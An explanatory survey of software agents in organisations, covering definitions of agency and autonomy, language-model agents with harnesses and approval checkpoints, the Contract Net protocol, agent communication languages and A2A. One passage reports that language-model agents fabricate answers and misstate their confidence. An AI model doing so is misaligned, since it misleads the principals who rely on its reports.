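# Software agents in organisations: definition, coordination, negotiation and governance

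## What a software agent is, and what situatedness and autonomy add

A software agent is a computer program that acts for a person or an organisation in surroundings it can sense and change, without needing an instruction at every step. One example is a purchasing program that monitors stock levels, requests prices from suppliers when a part runs low and places the order. A spreadsheet that recalculates when a clerk presses a key is not an agent. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) developed most of the vocabulary for such programs in the 1980s and 1990s, long before anyone could build them on large language models, the systems that generate text in today's chatbots.

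Crowston and Malone were already describing agents for organisations in the late 1980s, in *Computational agents to support cooperative work*, a working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management. Their examples, some existing and several hypothetical, were programs that sort a manager's mail, chase people whose subtasks are late, or bargain over a price. The paper also counted answering machines and vending machines as agents already in common use. Agents' jobs have since grown. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) report that organisations now use agents built on language models to process documents, answer customers, navigate knowledge bases and write code for live products.

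Mainstream AI began studying agents rather late. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, attributed this to researchers' habit of studying learning, reasoning and vision separately, in the belief that combining them into a whole agent would be straightforward. When interest did grow, people used the word "agent" for very different things. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, repeated the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. They saw little harm in disagreement as long as people were building useful systems, but worried that the term would become meaningless if nobody tried to define it.

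### The standard definition and one changed word

Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge gave the definition that became standard in 1998. An agent is a computer system, placed in some environment, that is "capable of flexible autonomous action in order to meet its design objectives". The environment is everything outside the agent that it can sense or change, which may include people, company databases and other agents. Flexibility has three parts: the agent responds to changes in time, takes the initiative towards its goals, and deals with other agents and people where that helps. Many older programs had one or two of these properties, but Jennings and colleagues require all of them in a single piece of software, and argue that this combination distinguishes agents from expert systems and ordinary distributed software.

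The 1998 definition adapts a list of four properties that Wooldridge and Jennings drew up in 1995: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. They called the list a "weak" notion of agency, meaning that few people would object to it. On the stronger notion, which many AI researchers preferred, an agent is also something that its builders describe or program in terms of belief, intention and obligation. The 1998 definition keeps to the weak notion. Its main novelty is to make the environment a separate condition, whereas the 1995 list mentioned it only in explaining reactivity and pro-activeness. In *On agent-based software engineering*, Jennings (2000) added the word "encapsulated", which requires an agent to have a clear boundary. He also described the conditions as necessary rather than sufficient, so others can add more.

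A later change of one word matters more for organisations. Payne (2013), in *Intelligent Agents*, a set of university lecture slides based on Wooldridge's teaching material, uses "delegated objectives" where the older text had "design objectives". Design objectives come from whoever built the system, while delegated objectives come from whoever gave it the job, who may have bought the system and never met its builders. The new wording therefore implies a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts.

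Crowston and Malone took the term "principal" from agency theory, a branch of economics that treats a firm as a web of relationships in which one party, the principal, depends on another, the agent, to carry out actions. The principal does not know everything the agent knows and cannot be sure that the agent will act in the principal's interest, so it spends money on supervision, bonuses and audits. Crowston and Malone thought computers might lower this cost, since a computer system has no interests of its own and its owner can fit it more closely to what the owner values. They added that a perfect fit would be expensive and might not be worth having.

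Crowston and Malone also noted that an agent's user and its principal can be different people. An employer can give staff a program that steers them on the employer's behalf, which Crowston and Malone called technical control. They thought people would accept agents more readily, and benefit more from them, when the direct user is also the principal. The phrase "design objectives" does not specify whose objectives they are.

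### Situatedness: the contrast with MYCIN

To be situated, a system must receive input directly from its environment and be able to change that environment by acting. The usual counterexample is MYCIN, an expert system (a program that reasons from a store of specialist rules) intended to help physicians treat blood infections. A doctor typed in facts about the patient and answered the program's questions. MYCIN derived a conclusion from its rules, and the doctor decided what to do with it. MYCIN was not situated because it relied on the doctor both to supply its input and to act on its conclusions. If the hospital had connected the same rules to its laboratory results and to an infusion pump, MYCIN would have been situated, even with no change to its medical knowledge.

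Situatedness concerns whether a system's errors affect its surroundings directly, and has nothing to do with expertise. When MYCIN was wrong, its mistake affected the patient only if a doctor acted on it. A situated system acts without such an intermediary, and it must also cope with surroundings that it only partly controls. Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, a textbook chapter with the same title as the 1995 survey, points out that the same action performed twice in apparently identical circumstances may have quite different effects. For example, turning on the heating does not warm a room if somebody has left the door open.

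Wooldridge also puts the idea in mathematical form. Let S be the set of states the environment can be in, and A the set of actions open to the agent. The agent is then a function

action: S* → A

where S* is the set of sequences of states, so that the agent's choice may depend on everything it has met so far. The environment is a function

env: S × A → ℘(S)

which takes the current state and the agent's action and gives the set of states that could follow (℘(S) stands for the collection of all subsets of S). If that set always has exactly one member, the environment is deterministic. Letting the two functions run against each other produces a history: a state, an action, a new state, another action, and so on, usually with no fixed end. MYCIN had a history of this kind with the doctor at the keyboard but none with a patient.

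An agent rarely sees the whole state. Wooldridge therefore adds a function see: S → P, which turns states into percepts, the signals that reach the agent. The agent cannot distinguish two states that produce the same percept. His example is a thermostat in a world with two facts, whether the room is warm enough and whether John Major is Prime Minister. There are four possible states but only two percepts, because the thermostat senses only temperature. Office software has the same limitation. A purchasing agent that reads a stock database cannot tell a full shelf from an empty one if nobody recorded that the stock had run out.

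### Autonomy: the contrast with an object

Jennings and colleagues admit that autonomy is hard to define. They use the term to mean that a system can act without direct intervention by people or other agents, and that it controls its own actions and internal state. They note that some researchers also require the system to learn from experience.

Comparing agents with objects shows most clearly what it means to control one's own actions. In object-oriented programming, a style used for much business software, an object combines data with operations on that data, called methods. An object can keep its data private and so control its state, but it has no comparable control over its behaviour. Once a programmer makes a method public, any other object can invoke it at any time, and the method runs. Jennings describes objects as totally obedient to one another.

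On this account, agents send each other requests. Wooldridge passes on a slogan for how this differs from calling an object: "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." If agent j asks agent i to perform an action, i may decline, because the action may not be in i's interest. The agent that receives the request therefore decides whether to act, whereas an object's caller makes that decision for it.

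This arrangement is useful when different organisations have built the parts of a system, because nobody can then assume that the parts serve a common goal. A single team that builds the whole system can make that assumption, so it is harmless for the parts to obey each other's requests. But a supplier would be foolish to let a customer's software rearrange the week's production in its scheduling system. It would want its own software to receive the request, evaluate it and, if necessary, decline.

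Wooldridge concedes that a programmer can build an agent with object-oriented tools by writing the refusal into the method itself. He claims only that the object model does not provide this by default. He adds that each agent has its own thread of control, so it keeps running without waiting to be called, whereas the standard object model has a single thread for the whole system.

### Flexibility: why a thermostat is not an agent, or not quite

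Situated and autonomous systems were common long before anyone wrote about agents. A thermostat senses a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off without human instruction. The Unix program xbiff monitors a user's incoming mail and displays an icon when a message arrives. Jennings and colleagues accept that both are situated and autonomous but deny that either is an agent, because neither is capable of flexible action. Complexity is not their criterion, since they group nuclear reactor control systems with thermostats.

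In Wooldridge's notation, a thermostat's decision function is "heater off if the temperature is OK, heater on otherwise". This depends only on the current state and not on history, and he calls any such system purely reactive. A thermostat responds promptly to change, which is one of the three parts of flexibility, but it lacks the other two. It does not switch to another way of warming the room when the heater fails, and it has no other agents to interact with.

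Programming an agent to take initiative towards a goal is easy, since any ordinary procedure is written to achieve one. But the programmer assumes that the environment will not change while the procedure runs and that the goal will still be worth achieving when it finishes. Programming an agent to react to events is also easy. Wooldridge thinks the hard part is balancing the two, so that an agent drops a plan that no longer makes sense but does not drop its plans at every interruption. He considered this problem essentially unsolved when he wrote. He observes that few people manage this balance well, citing the manager who persists with a doomed project and the one who keeps switching projects and finishes none.

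The history of the field supports his view. Planning programs of the 1970s, descended from the STRIPS system, held a symbolic model of the world and searched it for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal. Given enough time they could find a very good plan, but the search grew exponentially with the size of the task, and the plan could arrive too late to be useful. In the mid-1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite approach and built robots out of simple behaviours, each mapping what the robot sensed to an action, with no symbolic reasoning. His robots worked, but as Jennings and colleagues point out, a system that acts only on local information makes short-term decisions, and its builders have to find the right mixture of behaviours by laborious trial and error. By the early 1990s many researchers had settled on hybrids, typically with a fast reactive layer at the bottom,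 a layer of symbolic knowledge in the middle and a layer representing other agents' goals and beliefs at the top.

That top layer serves social ability, by which Wooldridge means getting something done with the help of others who do not share one's goals. This may require working out what they want and paying them for their help. He distinguishes social ability from exchanging data, which computers do all the time.

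The 1998 paper's verdict on the thermostat is less firm than it looks, because Wooldridge, one of its three authors, gives a different one in his textbook chapter. The chapter counts any control system as an agent, including thermostats and xbiff, though it doesn't count those two as *intelligent* agents. The 1998 paper requires flexibility of every agent, while the chapter requires it only of intelligent ones. The two texts agree on the facts about thermostats and differ only in how they define "agent".

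### Whether the definition lets in too much

A definition in terms of action easily becomes too broad. In an earlier survey, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, Wooldridge and Jennings considered the suggestion that an agent is anything that acts autonomously and rationally, where "rationally" means scoring well on some measure of value. They rejected it because even a transistor would qualify. A transistor is about the simplest electronic switch, but it operates without guidance, and one can always find a measure on which it does well.

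They were objecting to that older criterion, not to the later 1998 definition, which excludes transistors by requiring flexibility. But the same worry applies to the 1998 definition, since somebody has to decide what counts as flexible. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham, whom Wooldridge and Jennings quote, points out that one can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want current. The description fits the switch's behaviour, but Shoham objects that "it does not buy us anything", because we understand the mechanism well enough to do without the description.

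In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) collected about ten definitions then in circulation and tested several of them on a payroll program. Some classified it as an agent. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors. That definition covers every program if input counts as sensing and output counts as acting.

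Franklin and Graesser propose that an autonomous agent is a system within an environment, and part of it, that senses the environment and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally come back to it as input and it runs once, then stops until somebody calls it again. A spelling checker that a writer starts by hand fails for the same reasons, but one that monitors the writer's typing and corrects it as they go might qualify. A thermostat and a bacterium both qualify, and Franklin and Graesser accept this as a consequence of their definition.

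They do not require social ability, which makes their class much wider than the one Jennings and colleagues had in mind. They say it is too wide to be useful as it stands, and they meant it as a base to which others could add properties to define, for example, mobile agents or learning agents. Their definition is easier to apply than the 1998 wording, because anyone can check whether a program's outputs return to it as inputs and whether it keeps running, whereas nobody has specified how much initiative an agent needs.

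Franklin and Graesser also noted that in everyday use "agent" can mean someone who acts, or someone who acts in place of another with permission. They set out to define the first, since anyone who acts for another must be able to act. The change from "design objectives" to "delegated objectives" brings the standard definition closer to the second, which is the meaning a company intends when it appoints a purchasing agent.

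The usual reply is that these borderline cases do not matter much. Russell and Norvig, as Franklin and Graesser quote them, call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". Wooldridge and Jennings similarly treat describing machines in terms of beliefs and wants as an abstraction. It is pointless for a light switch but useful for a computer, since even someone with the full circuit diagram would not use the diagram to explain why a menu appeared after a mouse click. On this view, agency comes in degrees, and what matters is whether treating a system as an agent is the easiest way to predict or build it.

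Jennings argued for agents on engineering grounds. Large software systems have many parts, and designers cannot foresee every occasion on which those parts will need to interact. He argued that it is more realistic to let the parts decide at run time which other parts to contact and how to respond. His argument rested on how well agents suit this kind of problem. He acknowledged that measurements of productivity and reliability against other methods would have been the most convincing evidence, but none existed at the time for agents or for competing techniques.

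That reply is enough for an engineer, who can stop using the abstraction when it stops helping. It is less useful to anyone who needs a yes or no answer, such as a compliance officer applying a policy on "agents" or a court deciding who is responsible for what a program did.

### Autonomous from whom, and about what

In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (1995) argued that autonomy is a relation between a system and whatever it is autonomous from, and objected to treating it as a quantity that a system has more or less of. A system may be autonomous from its physical surroundings, in that stimuli do not simply drive its behaviour, or from other agents that might influence, control or exploit it.

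He later added, in a commentary in Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012), *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, that autonomy also depends on the matter in question. An agent can plan independently of another agent but still need its permission, or depend on it for one resource and not for another. He thought two kinds of autonomy were especially important. Goal autonomy means that a system has motives of its own, whereas most software only carries out orders with some freedom over timing and means. Autonomy in believing means that a system has independent sources of information, so it can resist a false report.

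The purchasing agent, for example, may be autonomous from the purchasing clerk in choosing a supplier, but it has no autonomy over orders above a certain sum, which a manager has to approve. It has no goal autonomy, since the company decides what it is for. If its only source on prices is the suppliers' own catalogues, it has very little autonomy in believing, and a supplier who misstates a price will mislead it. A single figure for "how autonomous" the agent is would not convey these differences. Payne's slides show autonomy as a spectrum from simple machines to people, and add that it is adjustable, with the agent handing decisions to a higher authority when that is beneficial. The spectrum is a reasonable first picture, but a company that relied on it could easily adjust the wrong kind of autonomy.

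Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) applied the analysis to organisations in *Founding Autonomy*. Joining a group or an organisation limits an agent's autonomy, because norms and other members constrain it. Membership may also give the agent new powers and resources, and can even increase its autonomy. For example, a purchasing agent with a company account must follow rules that a free-standing program does not, but the account also lets it buy things.

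Not everyone thinks software can be autonomous. Antonio Chella, a roboticist whose commentary appears in the same collection by Duch and colleagues, argued that a seriously autonomous agent needs a body to interact closely with the world over a long period, and that this interaction should change the agent's own structure. He acknowledged that even advanced robots of the time failed this test, because their designers had hard-wired the rules. Chella was interested in something deeper than office automation, and under his standard a firm would need another term for the program that places its orders.

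### Cooperation, coordination and negotiation

A multi-agent system is one built as several interacting agents. Jennings and colleagues name three common kinds of interaction. Cooperation is working together towards a common aim. Coordination is organising activities so that they help, or at least do not hinder, one another. Negotiation is reaching an agreement that every party can accept.

Payne's slides illustrate coordination and negotiation with everyday examples. Two people who want to use something that only one can use at a time need to coordinate, whatever they think of each other. If one housemate wants to watch a film, the other wants the football, and they have one television, they can negotiate to watch football tonight and a film tomorrow. Negotiation is thus one way to coordinate, and the natural one when nobody has the authority to give orders. The parties usually exchange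 offers and counter-offers under a protocol that fixes which messages each side may send and in what order. A successful negotiation ends in commitments, which a party may drop only under stated conditions.

The difficulty of coordinating agents depends on whether they share a goal. Some early work assumed *benevolence*, which Wooldridge and Jennings define as the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals and that each will therefore always try to do what others ask. They also list *veracity*, the assumption that an agent will not knowingly pass on false information. Both assumptions are sensible when one owner has built all the agents to do one job. The remaining problem is deciding which agent should do what, and each agent can accept the others' reports without checking for deception.

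A self-interested agent, by contrast, pursues its own principal's objectives, which may conflict with those of the other party's principal. The term does not imply greed or an inner life. Such an agent may refuse a request, ask for payment, or conceal how much it would pay. Crowston and Malone sketched a bargaining rule that shows why concealment matters. Suppose a seller asks a price x, and the buyer will pay at most y, which is less than x. Negotiation theorists call y the buyer's reservation value, the worst terms it will accept before walking away. The buyer's agent offers 2y − x, and responds to each new price in the same way. If the seller asks 120 and the buyer's limit is 100, the agent offers 80. The midpoint is exactly 100, so a seller who proposes to split the difference arrives at the buyer's limit.

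A seller who knows the rule can work out the buyer's limit by averaging the asking price and the counter-offer. Crowston and Malone remarked that companies would therefore keep their negotiating rules extremely secret and might add some randomness to mislead anyone trying to infer them.

One company may well contain both benevolent and self-interested agents. Jennings stressed that agents typically interact within an organisational context, as peers in a team or as manager and subordinate, and that the relationship shapes their behaviour. Two departments of the same firm have a common employer but separate budgets, and whoever designs the system decides which kind of agent each should have.

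Whether a program counts as one agent or several is also partly a choice. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that looks after a Unix file system. One component moves through the directories, another compresses files, another makes backups, and a fourth puts the program to sleep when the machine is busy. Each component senses, acts and keeps going, so each passes their test for an agent on its own. Sumpy is therefore both a single agent and a multi-agent system.

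### The parts of a language-model agent

The work discussed so far predates large language models, and Reid and colleagues describe today's agents in rather different terms. An agent based on a language model works in a loop in which it plans how to make progress on its task, acts on the environment with the tools available, and observes what happened. For their purposes, a system without this loop, such as a single prompt and its answer, is not an AI agent.

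They divide such an agent into three parts. The *model* does the planning and reasoning. The *harness* is the software that keeps the loop going by translating the model's output into actions and the results of those actions into input for the model. The *scaffold* is further software that gives the model access to particular tools and services, or to aids such as a memory module. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known harnesses for programming.

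Suppose somebody in accounts asks such an agent why a customer has not paid an invoice. The model writes text equivalent to "look up invoice 4471". The harness recognises this as a tool request and runs the query on the billing system, which the scaffold has given it access to. The result is added to the conversation record as text, and it shows that the invoice went to an old address. The model then requests the current address and, once it has that, produces a corrected invoice, ready to send. A company can install approval checkpoints in the harness, so the harness may stop here and wait for a person to approve. Reid and colleagues define autonomy as the degree to which the agent can decide on actions and carry them out independently, so the same model can be more autonomous in one company than in another, depending on which actions need approval.

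This corresponds fairly well to the older theory. Wooldridge's formalism includes agents with an internal state. A function called *next* updates that state after every percept, and the agent then uses it to select an action. In a language-model agent, the growing record of the task serves as the internal state, the harness adds each new observation to it, and the model selects the action. A language model behind a plain chat window, much like MYCIN, relies on a person to bring it the facts and carry out its advice. The harness and scaffold make it situated by connecting it to tools in a loop.

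The loop does not make an agent competent. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent improvement to how developers now train the models, particularly by rewarding them on tasks where a program can check the answer. Agents therefore do best at writing software, where errors surface quickly, and struggle more in law, where a qualified practitioner must check the work, and in long-range planning, where early mistakes compound. Language models also fabricate answers, misstate their confidence, and lose track of a task as the record grows. When they lose track, they fail to maintain the balance between goals and events that Wooldridge thought was so hard to build.

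Reid and colleagues caution that when they write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces output we would associate with planning if it came from a person. They make no claim about whether it has understanding or intent. Wooldridge and Jennings treated talk of machine beliefs in much the same way thirty years earlier.

### Four systems against the conditions

The table applies the 1998 conditions to four systems. The entries for the thermostat and MYCIN follow Jennings and colleagues. The other two columns extend their conditions to systems that did not exist when they wrote.

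| Condition | Thermostat | MYCIN | Chatbot without tools | Language-model agent with access to company systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situated: senses and changes its environment directly | Yes: reads the temperature, switches the heating | No: a doctor supplies the facts and acts on the advice | No, unless a conversation counts as an environment | Yes: reads and alters records through its tools |
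| Autonomous: acts without direct intervention, controls its own actions | Yes, in the thin sense | No: works only in consultation with a user | Hardly: replies when somebody writes | Yes, within its permissions and approval checkpoints |
| Responsive to change | Yes, to one variable | Only to the user's answers | Only to the user's messages | Yes, at each turn of the loop |
| Takes initiative towards goals | No | Slightly: asks for the facts it needs | Slightly: may ask or suggest | Yes in choosing steps; the task comes from the principal |
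| Social: deals with people or other agents | No | With its user only | With its user only | Yes, with people and with other agents |
| Verdict on the 1998 conditions | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent |
| Grounds for another verdict | Wooldridge and Franklin and Graesser count it as an agent | The 1995 wording lets a user serve as the environment | As for MYCIN | Chella requires a body |

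The situatedness entries for MYCIN and the chatbot are less certain than they look. In 1995 Wooldridge and Jennings included "a user via a graphical user interface" in their list of possible environments for an agent. If a user can be the whole environment, then a chatbot senses its environment whenever somebody types and changes it whenever somebody reads the reply, and so did MYCIN. A chatbot even meets Franklin and Graesser's condition that a system's actions should affect what it senses later, because its replies influence what the person types next. It fits their requirement of continuous activity less well, because it is idle between messages. Reid and colleagues avoid this dispute by requiring the loop. Their criterion is probably the better one for an organisation, because a chatbot's bad advice takes effect only if a person acts on it.

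Few people would now deny that the system in the last column is an agent, but its entry for autonomy is doubtful. The company that puts the agent to work writes its instructions, can read and edit the record it works from, and can withdraw its access to the billing system in the middle of a task, so the agent has little control over its own internal state. Crowston and Malone called agents in this position "semiautonomous" because they often refer matters to the principal and because the principal can always inspect and change the rules they follow. The first reason still holds wherever a company has set up approval checkpoints. The second held for a mail-sorting agent, whose owner had written the rules and could read them, but it holds only partly for a language model. Anyone at the company can read the model's instructions, but according to Reid and colleagues, scientists still find its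 lapses difficult to characterise.

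## The Contract Net: announcing tasks and inviting bids

The Contract Net allocates tasks among cooperating agents much as a public body puts a contract out to tender. An agent with a task to assign announces it, other agents bid, and the announcing agent picks a winner. Reid Smith, who worked for a Canadian defence laboratory, first wrote about the idea in *The Contract Net* (1977) and specified it in full in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980).

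Smith's agents, which he called nodes, were separate processors, each holding several problem-solving procedures. They shared no memory, and no central machine controlled them. Smith used the term *connection problem* for the difficulty of matching waiting tasks to idle nodes. Part of the problem is spreading the load evenly. The other part, which he called focus, is choosing useful tasks and the right procedures for them. This is hard because a program searching for a solution generates many tasks that lead nowhere, and its designer usually cannot say beforehand which procedure suits which task. An idle node, in turn, must find a task worth doing.

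Smith therefore let nodes with tasks and nodes without them search for each other at the same time. For any one task, the node that hands it out is the *manager* and the node that carries it out is the *contractor*. A contractor that splits its task and announces the pieces also becomes their manager, so a hierarchy forms as the work proceeds without anyone having designed it.

He described the exchange as negotiation, though it is a limited kind. Information flows both ways and each party must choose the other to form a contract, but neither makes a counter-offer. Agents bargained over terms in later systems such as ADEPT, where they represented departments of British Telecom.

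### The sensing network and its messages

Smith demonstrated the protocol in a simulation called CNET, in which a network of nodes spread over a large area builds and maintains a map of vehicle traffic. Some nodes have sensors but little processing power. Others have plenty of processing power but no sensors, so when the network starts up, they have to recruit sensor nodes to collect signals and extract their main features, which Smith called the signal task.

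Managers select contractors that are spread well across their area and have a suitable mix of sensor types, while sensor nodes select the nearest manager to minimise communication problems. The table lists the messages used to agree a contract, with the contents from Smith's example where he gives them.

| Message | Sender | What it contains | In the signal task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task announcement | Manager | Short description of the task; conditions for bidding; what a bid should include; deadline | Signal task, with the manager's position; bidders must have a sensor and be in area A; they should give their position and the name and type of each sensor; 17:30 GMT on 28 February 1979 |
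| Bid | Would-be contractor | The bidder's relevant abilities | Position; two sensors of type S and one of type T |
| Award | Manager | Full specification of the task | Use the two sensors of type S |
| Interim or final report | Contractor | Results so far, or the finished result | Signal features |
| Termination | Manager | The name of the contract to stop | None in the example |

Each node that receives an announcement first checks whether it is eligible. In the example, this check excludes nodes without sensors and nodes outside area A, so the manager doesn't have to read bids from nodes that can't do the task. An eligible node then ranks the announcement against others it has received, in this case by distance. Smith decided against giving each task a single priority number, because that would mean assuming that all nodes use the same criteria for importance and that importance can be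 measured on one scale.

The sensor node bids just before the deadline set by the nearest manager. A bid may also request something the bidder lacks, such as a procedure for analysing frequencies, which the manager sends with the award. A node can request only what can be sent in a message, so it cannot ask for a sensor.

The manager ranks bids as they arrive and may award the task as soon as one is good enough. If the deadline passes first, it can take the best bid it has or announce the task again. It does not notify losing bidders, because Smith thought that doing so would add too much traffic.

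The contractor queues the task until its processor is free, then executes it. While it waits for a subcontractor, it may suspend the task and work on another contract. It reports to the manager at the end, or at intervals if the manager needs partial results. A termination message stops the contract and all its outstanding subcontracts. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again.

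When an announcement draws no bids, the manager cannot tell whether the suitable nodes are all busy, no node is capable, or the capable ones have ranked other tasks higher. Smith therefore let the manager demand an immediate reply of "busy", "ineligible" or "low ranking". The manager can then try again later, or loosen its conditions if every reply is "ineligible". When the whole network is overloaded and task announcements only add to the traffic, idle nodes can announce their availability instead. A manager that already knows the right node can skip the bidding and send it a *directed contract*, which the node may refuse with reasons.

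Smith thought the protocol was best suited to problems that break into a hierarchy of fairly independent subtasks. He also acknowledged that it supplies only the slots, and that users must do the difficult job of deciding what to put in them for a given problem.

### Why the order of announcements matters

A manager in the Contract Net awards a task on the bids it has, without knowing which tasks will come up next. Suppose two agents, A and B, can each take one task, at these costs:

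| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 | 5 |
| Agent B | 6 | 12 |

If the manager announces task 1 first, A bids 4, B bids 6, and A wins. When the manager announces task 2, A has no capacity left, so B does it for 12 and the total is 16. Giving task 1 to B and task 2 to A would reduce the total to 6 + 5 = 11. Announcing task 2 first would lead to that result, but the manager has no reason to choose that order.

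Both agents bid honestly, and each task went to the lowest bidder available. The problem is that A's bid is only 2 lower than B's on task 1 but 7 lower on task 2, and no agent in the protocol compares those differences.

In the 1990s the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm worked out several remedies. The first, in *An Implementation of the Contract Net Protocol Based on Marginal Cost Calculations* (1993), was a general rule for pricing bids. If c(T) is the least an agent must spend to do a set of tasks T, its bid for a further task t should be

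c(T ∪ {t}) − c(T),

the amount by which the new task raises its total cost. Sandholm applied this to deliveries. A lorry already going to a town can take another parcel there for next to nothing, while the same parcel is expensive for a lorry heading elsewhere. The manager can use the same calculation to find the most it should pay, which is what it saves by handing the task over.

Marginal-cost bids alone do not fix the problem in the example. A holds no other task when task 1 is announced, so its marginal cost is 4 and it still wins. Marginal-cost bids do help with task 2 if A may subcontract. A could then pay B 6 to take over task 1 and do task 2 itself for 5. This would raise A's spending from 4 to 11, so A could bid its marginal cost of 7 for task 2 and beat B's bid of 12. But A would need to find out what B charges for task 1, and under Smith's protocol B's earlier bid went only to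 the manager.

The agents can also correct the allocation by re-contracting after both tasks have been awarded. Neither has room for a second task, so they have to swap. A's cost rises from 4 to 5 and B's falls from 12 to 6, which reduces the total cost from 16 to 11. Any payment from B to A between 1 and 6 leaves both better off.

Sandholm generalised this in *Contract Types for Satisficing Task Allocation* (1998). He distinguished contracts that move one task, contracts that move a bundle, swaps, and deals among more than two agents. If agents accept only immediately profitable deals and may use only one of these types, they can get stuck in a poor allocation. He proved that if a single contract may combine all four types, a sequence of profitable deals always reaches the best allocation in a finite number of steps. That number can be very large, which limits the proof's practical value.

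Sandholm's third remedy makes bids less binding. Bids were binding in Smith's version, and a node that won two contracts queued them. Smith accepted the uneven load because letting nodes refuse awards would require at least one more message per transaction, but he called such choices tentative. In *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (1996), Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed contracts that either party may leave by paying a penalty fixed in advance.

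In the example, suppose A charges just under B's cost each time, the most it can ask and still win. Task 1 then earns A a profit of about 2, and task 2 would earn it about 7. A gains about 5 by switching, so it will break its first contract if the penalty is below 5, and B can then take task 1. This threshold equals the saving to the whole system, 16 − 11. If the penalty is higher, A keeps its first contract and the total cost remains 16.

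If breaking a contract carried no penalty, a self-interested agent could bid for everything and keep only the most profitable contracts, and no manager could rely on it. But with penalties, an agent that wants to leave a contract may wait in the hope that the other side will leave first and pay. Sandholm and Lesser showed that even when agents do this, both parties can benefit more from breakable contracts than from unbreakable ones. ARCHON, a system used in running an electricity grid, instead relied on joint commitments between agents with a shared goal.

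### What makes a message a bid

A bid can be binding only if the sender and receiver both understand it as a bid. This was easy in CNET because one designer could write the procedures for every node. Agents from different companies need a common language with agreed meanings, and researchers turned to philosophy for a starting point.

J. L. Austin observed in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people often act by speaking. Someone who says "I promise to deliver on Friday" makes a promise by saying so. John Searle later sorted such *speech acts* into kinds, including assertions, directives (attempts to get someone to do something) and commissives (which commit the speaker to doing something). The same content, delivery on Friday, can appear in a report, a request or a promise. In the Contract Net, an announcement is roughly a directive, a bid is a commissive and a final report is an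 assertion.

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, implemented this distinction in software. Tim Finin and other researchers developed it in the early 1990s in a programme funded by the US defence research agency. Every message opens with a *performative*, a word such as "tell", "ask-one" or "advertise" that names the kind of act. Other fields give the sender, the receiver, and the language and vocabulary of the content. A program can therefore route a message or identify it as a question without interpreting its content.

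The early descriptions of the performatives were informal, so implementers could interpret them differently. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, in *Communicative Actions for Artificial Agents* (1995), also pointed out that KQML had no commissives. An agent could tell, ask and advertise but had no standard way to promise, which made KQML awkward to use for a Contract Net.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, tried to do better with a language of 22 communicative acts, each with a formal definition. Its act "inform" shows the method. Agent i may inform agent j of a statement φ only if, leaving aside a clause about uncertainty,

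B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i Bif_j φ.

Here B_i means "i believes", and Bif_j φ means that j believes either φ or its negation. In words, i believes φ and does not think that j already has a belief about whether φ is true. The intended effect is B_j φ, that j comes to believe φ.

FIPA published its own version of the Contract Net. The manager, which FIPA calls the initiator, sends a "call for proposals" that describes the task and any conditions. Each participant answers with "propose" or "refuse" by a deadline. The initiator sends "accept-proposal" to the winner or winners and "reject-proposal" to the rest. A winner sends "inform" when the task is done, or "failure" if it cannot complete the task. In the example above, A and B would send proposals at 4 and 6, and B would receive a rejection message, which Smith had left out to save traffic.

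In *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998), Munindar Singh objected to FIPA's approach of defining messages by what the sender believes and intends, because nobody outside the sender can check that. Suppose A informs the manager that task 1 is complete. A has followed the rule only if it believes this, but the message log is the same either way. The manager belongs to another company and cannot look inside A. Even if it could, A might be an ordinary program with nothing in it that clearly counts as a belief. The definition also assumes that agents are sincere, which competitors cannot take for granted.

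Bids have this problem as much as reports do. FIPA defines "propose" as a kind of "inform", in which the sender states that it will intend to do the task if the receiver wants it done. Under that definition, a false bid misreports the sender's intention, and no outsider can detect this.

Singh's alternative was to define a message by the public commitment it creates. In the notation that he and his colleagues later used, C(x, y, p, q) means that x is committed to y to bring about q if p becomes true. A's bid then creates

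C(A, manager, award of task 1 at price 4, task 1 done).

The award makes the condition true, so A now owes the work unconditionally, and doing the task discharges the commitment. If A has not done it by an agreed time, anyone can establish the breach from the log and the current time, without asking what A believed. Similarly, an agent that informs another of something commits itself to its being true, and is answerable if it is false, whether it lied or made a mistake. This view of commitments also fits Sandholm and Lesser's penalties, which an agent pays to cancel a commitment.

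Commitments specify what a message does in public but do not explain why an agent would want to send it. A designer whose agent plans its own messages needs that explanation, and definitions based on belief and intention supply it. With commitments, somebody also has to judge whether "task 1 done" is true, and the two companies may disagree. Still, Singh's argument looks decisive between organisations, since a rule that nobody can check gives a customer very little protection. FIPA's own text on the Contract Net partly supports his argument, because it describes proposals as binding and the winner as acquiring a commitment, although the formal definition of "propose" contains only beliefs and intentions.

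### Agent2Agent: cards and tasks

Language models can read ordinary prose, and recent protocols use this ability to handle much of what FIPA tried to define. The best known is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced on 9 April 2025 for agents built by different companies. The Linux Foundation (2025), a non-profit that hosts open software projects, took it over that June. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into it in August 2025. Since 17 August 2026 A2A has been at the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation also hosts. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists 1.0.1 as the stable version in November 2026 and 1.1 as a release candidate.

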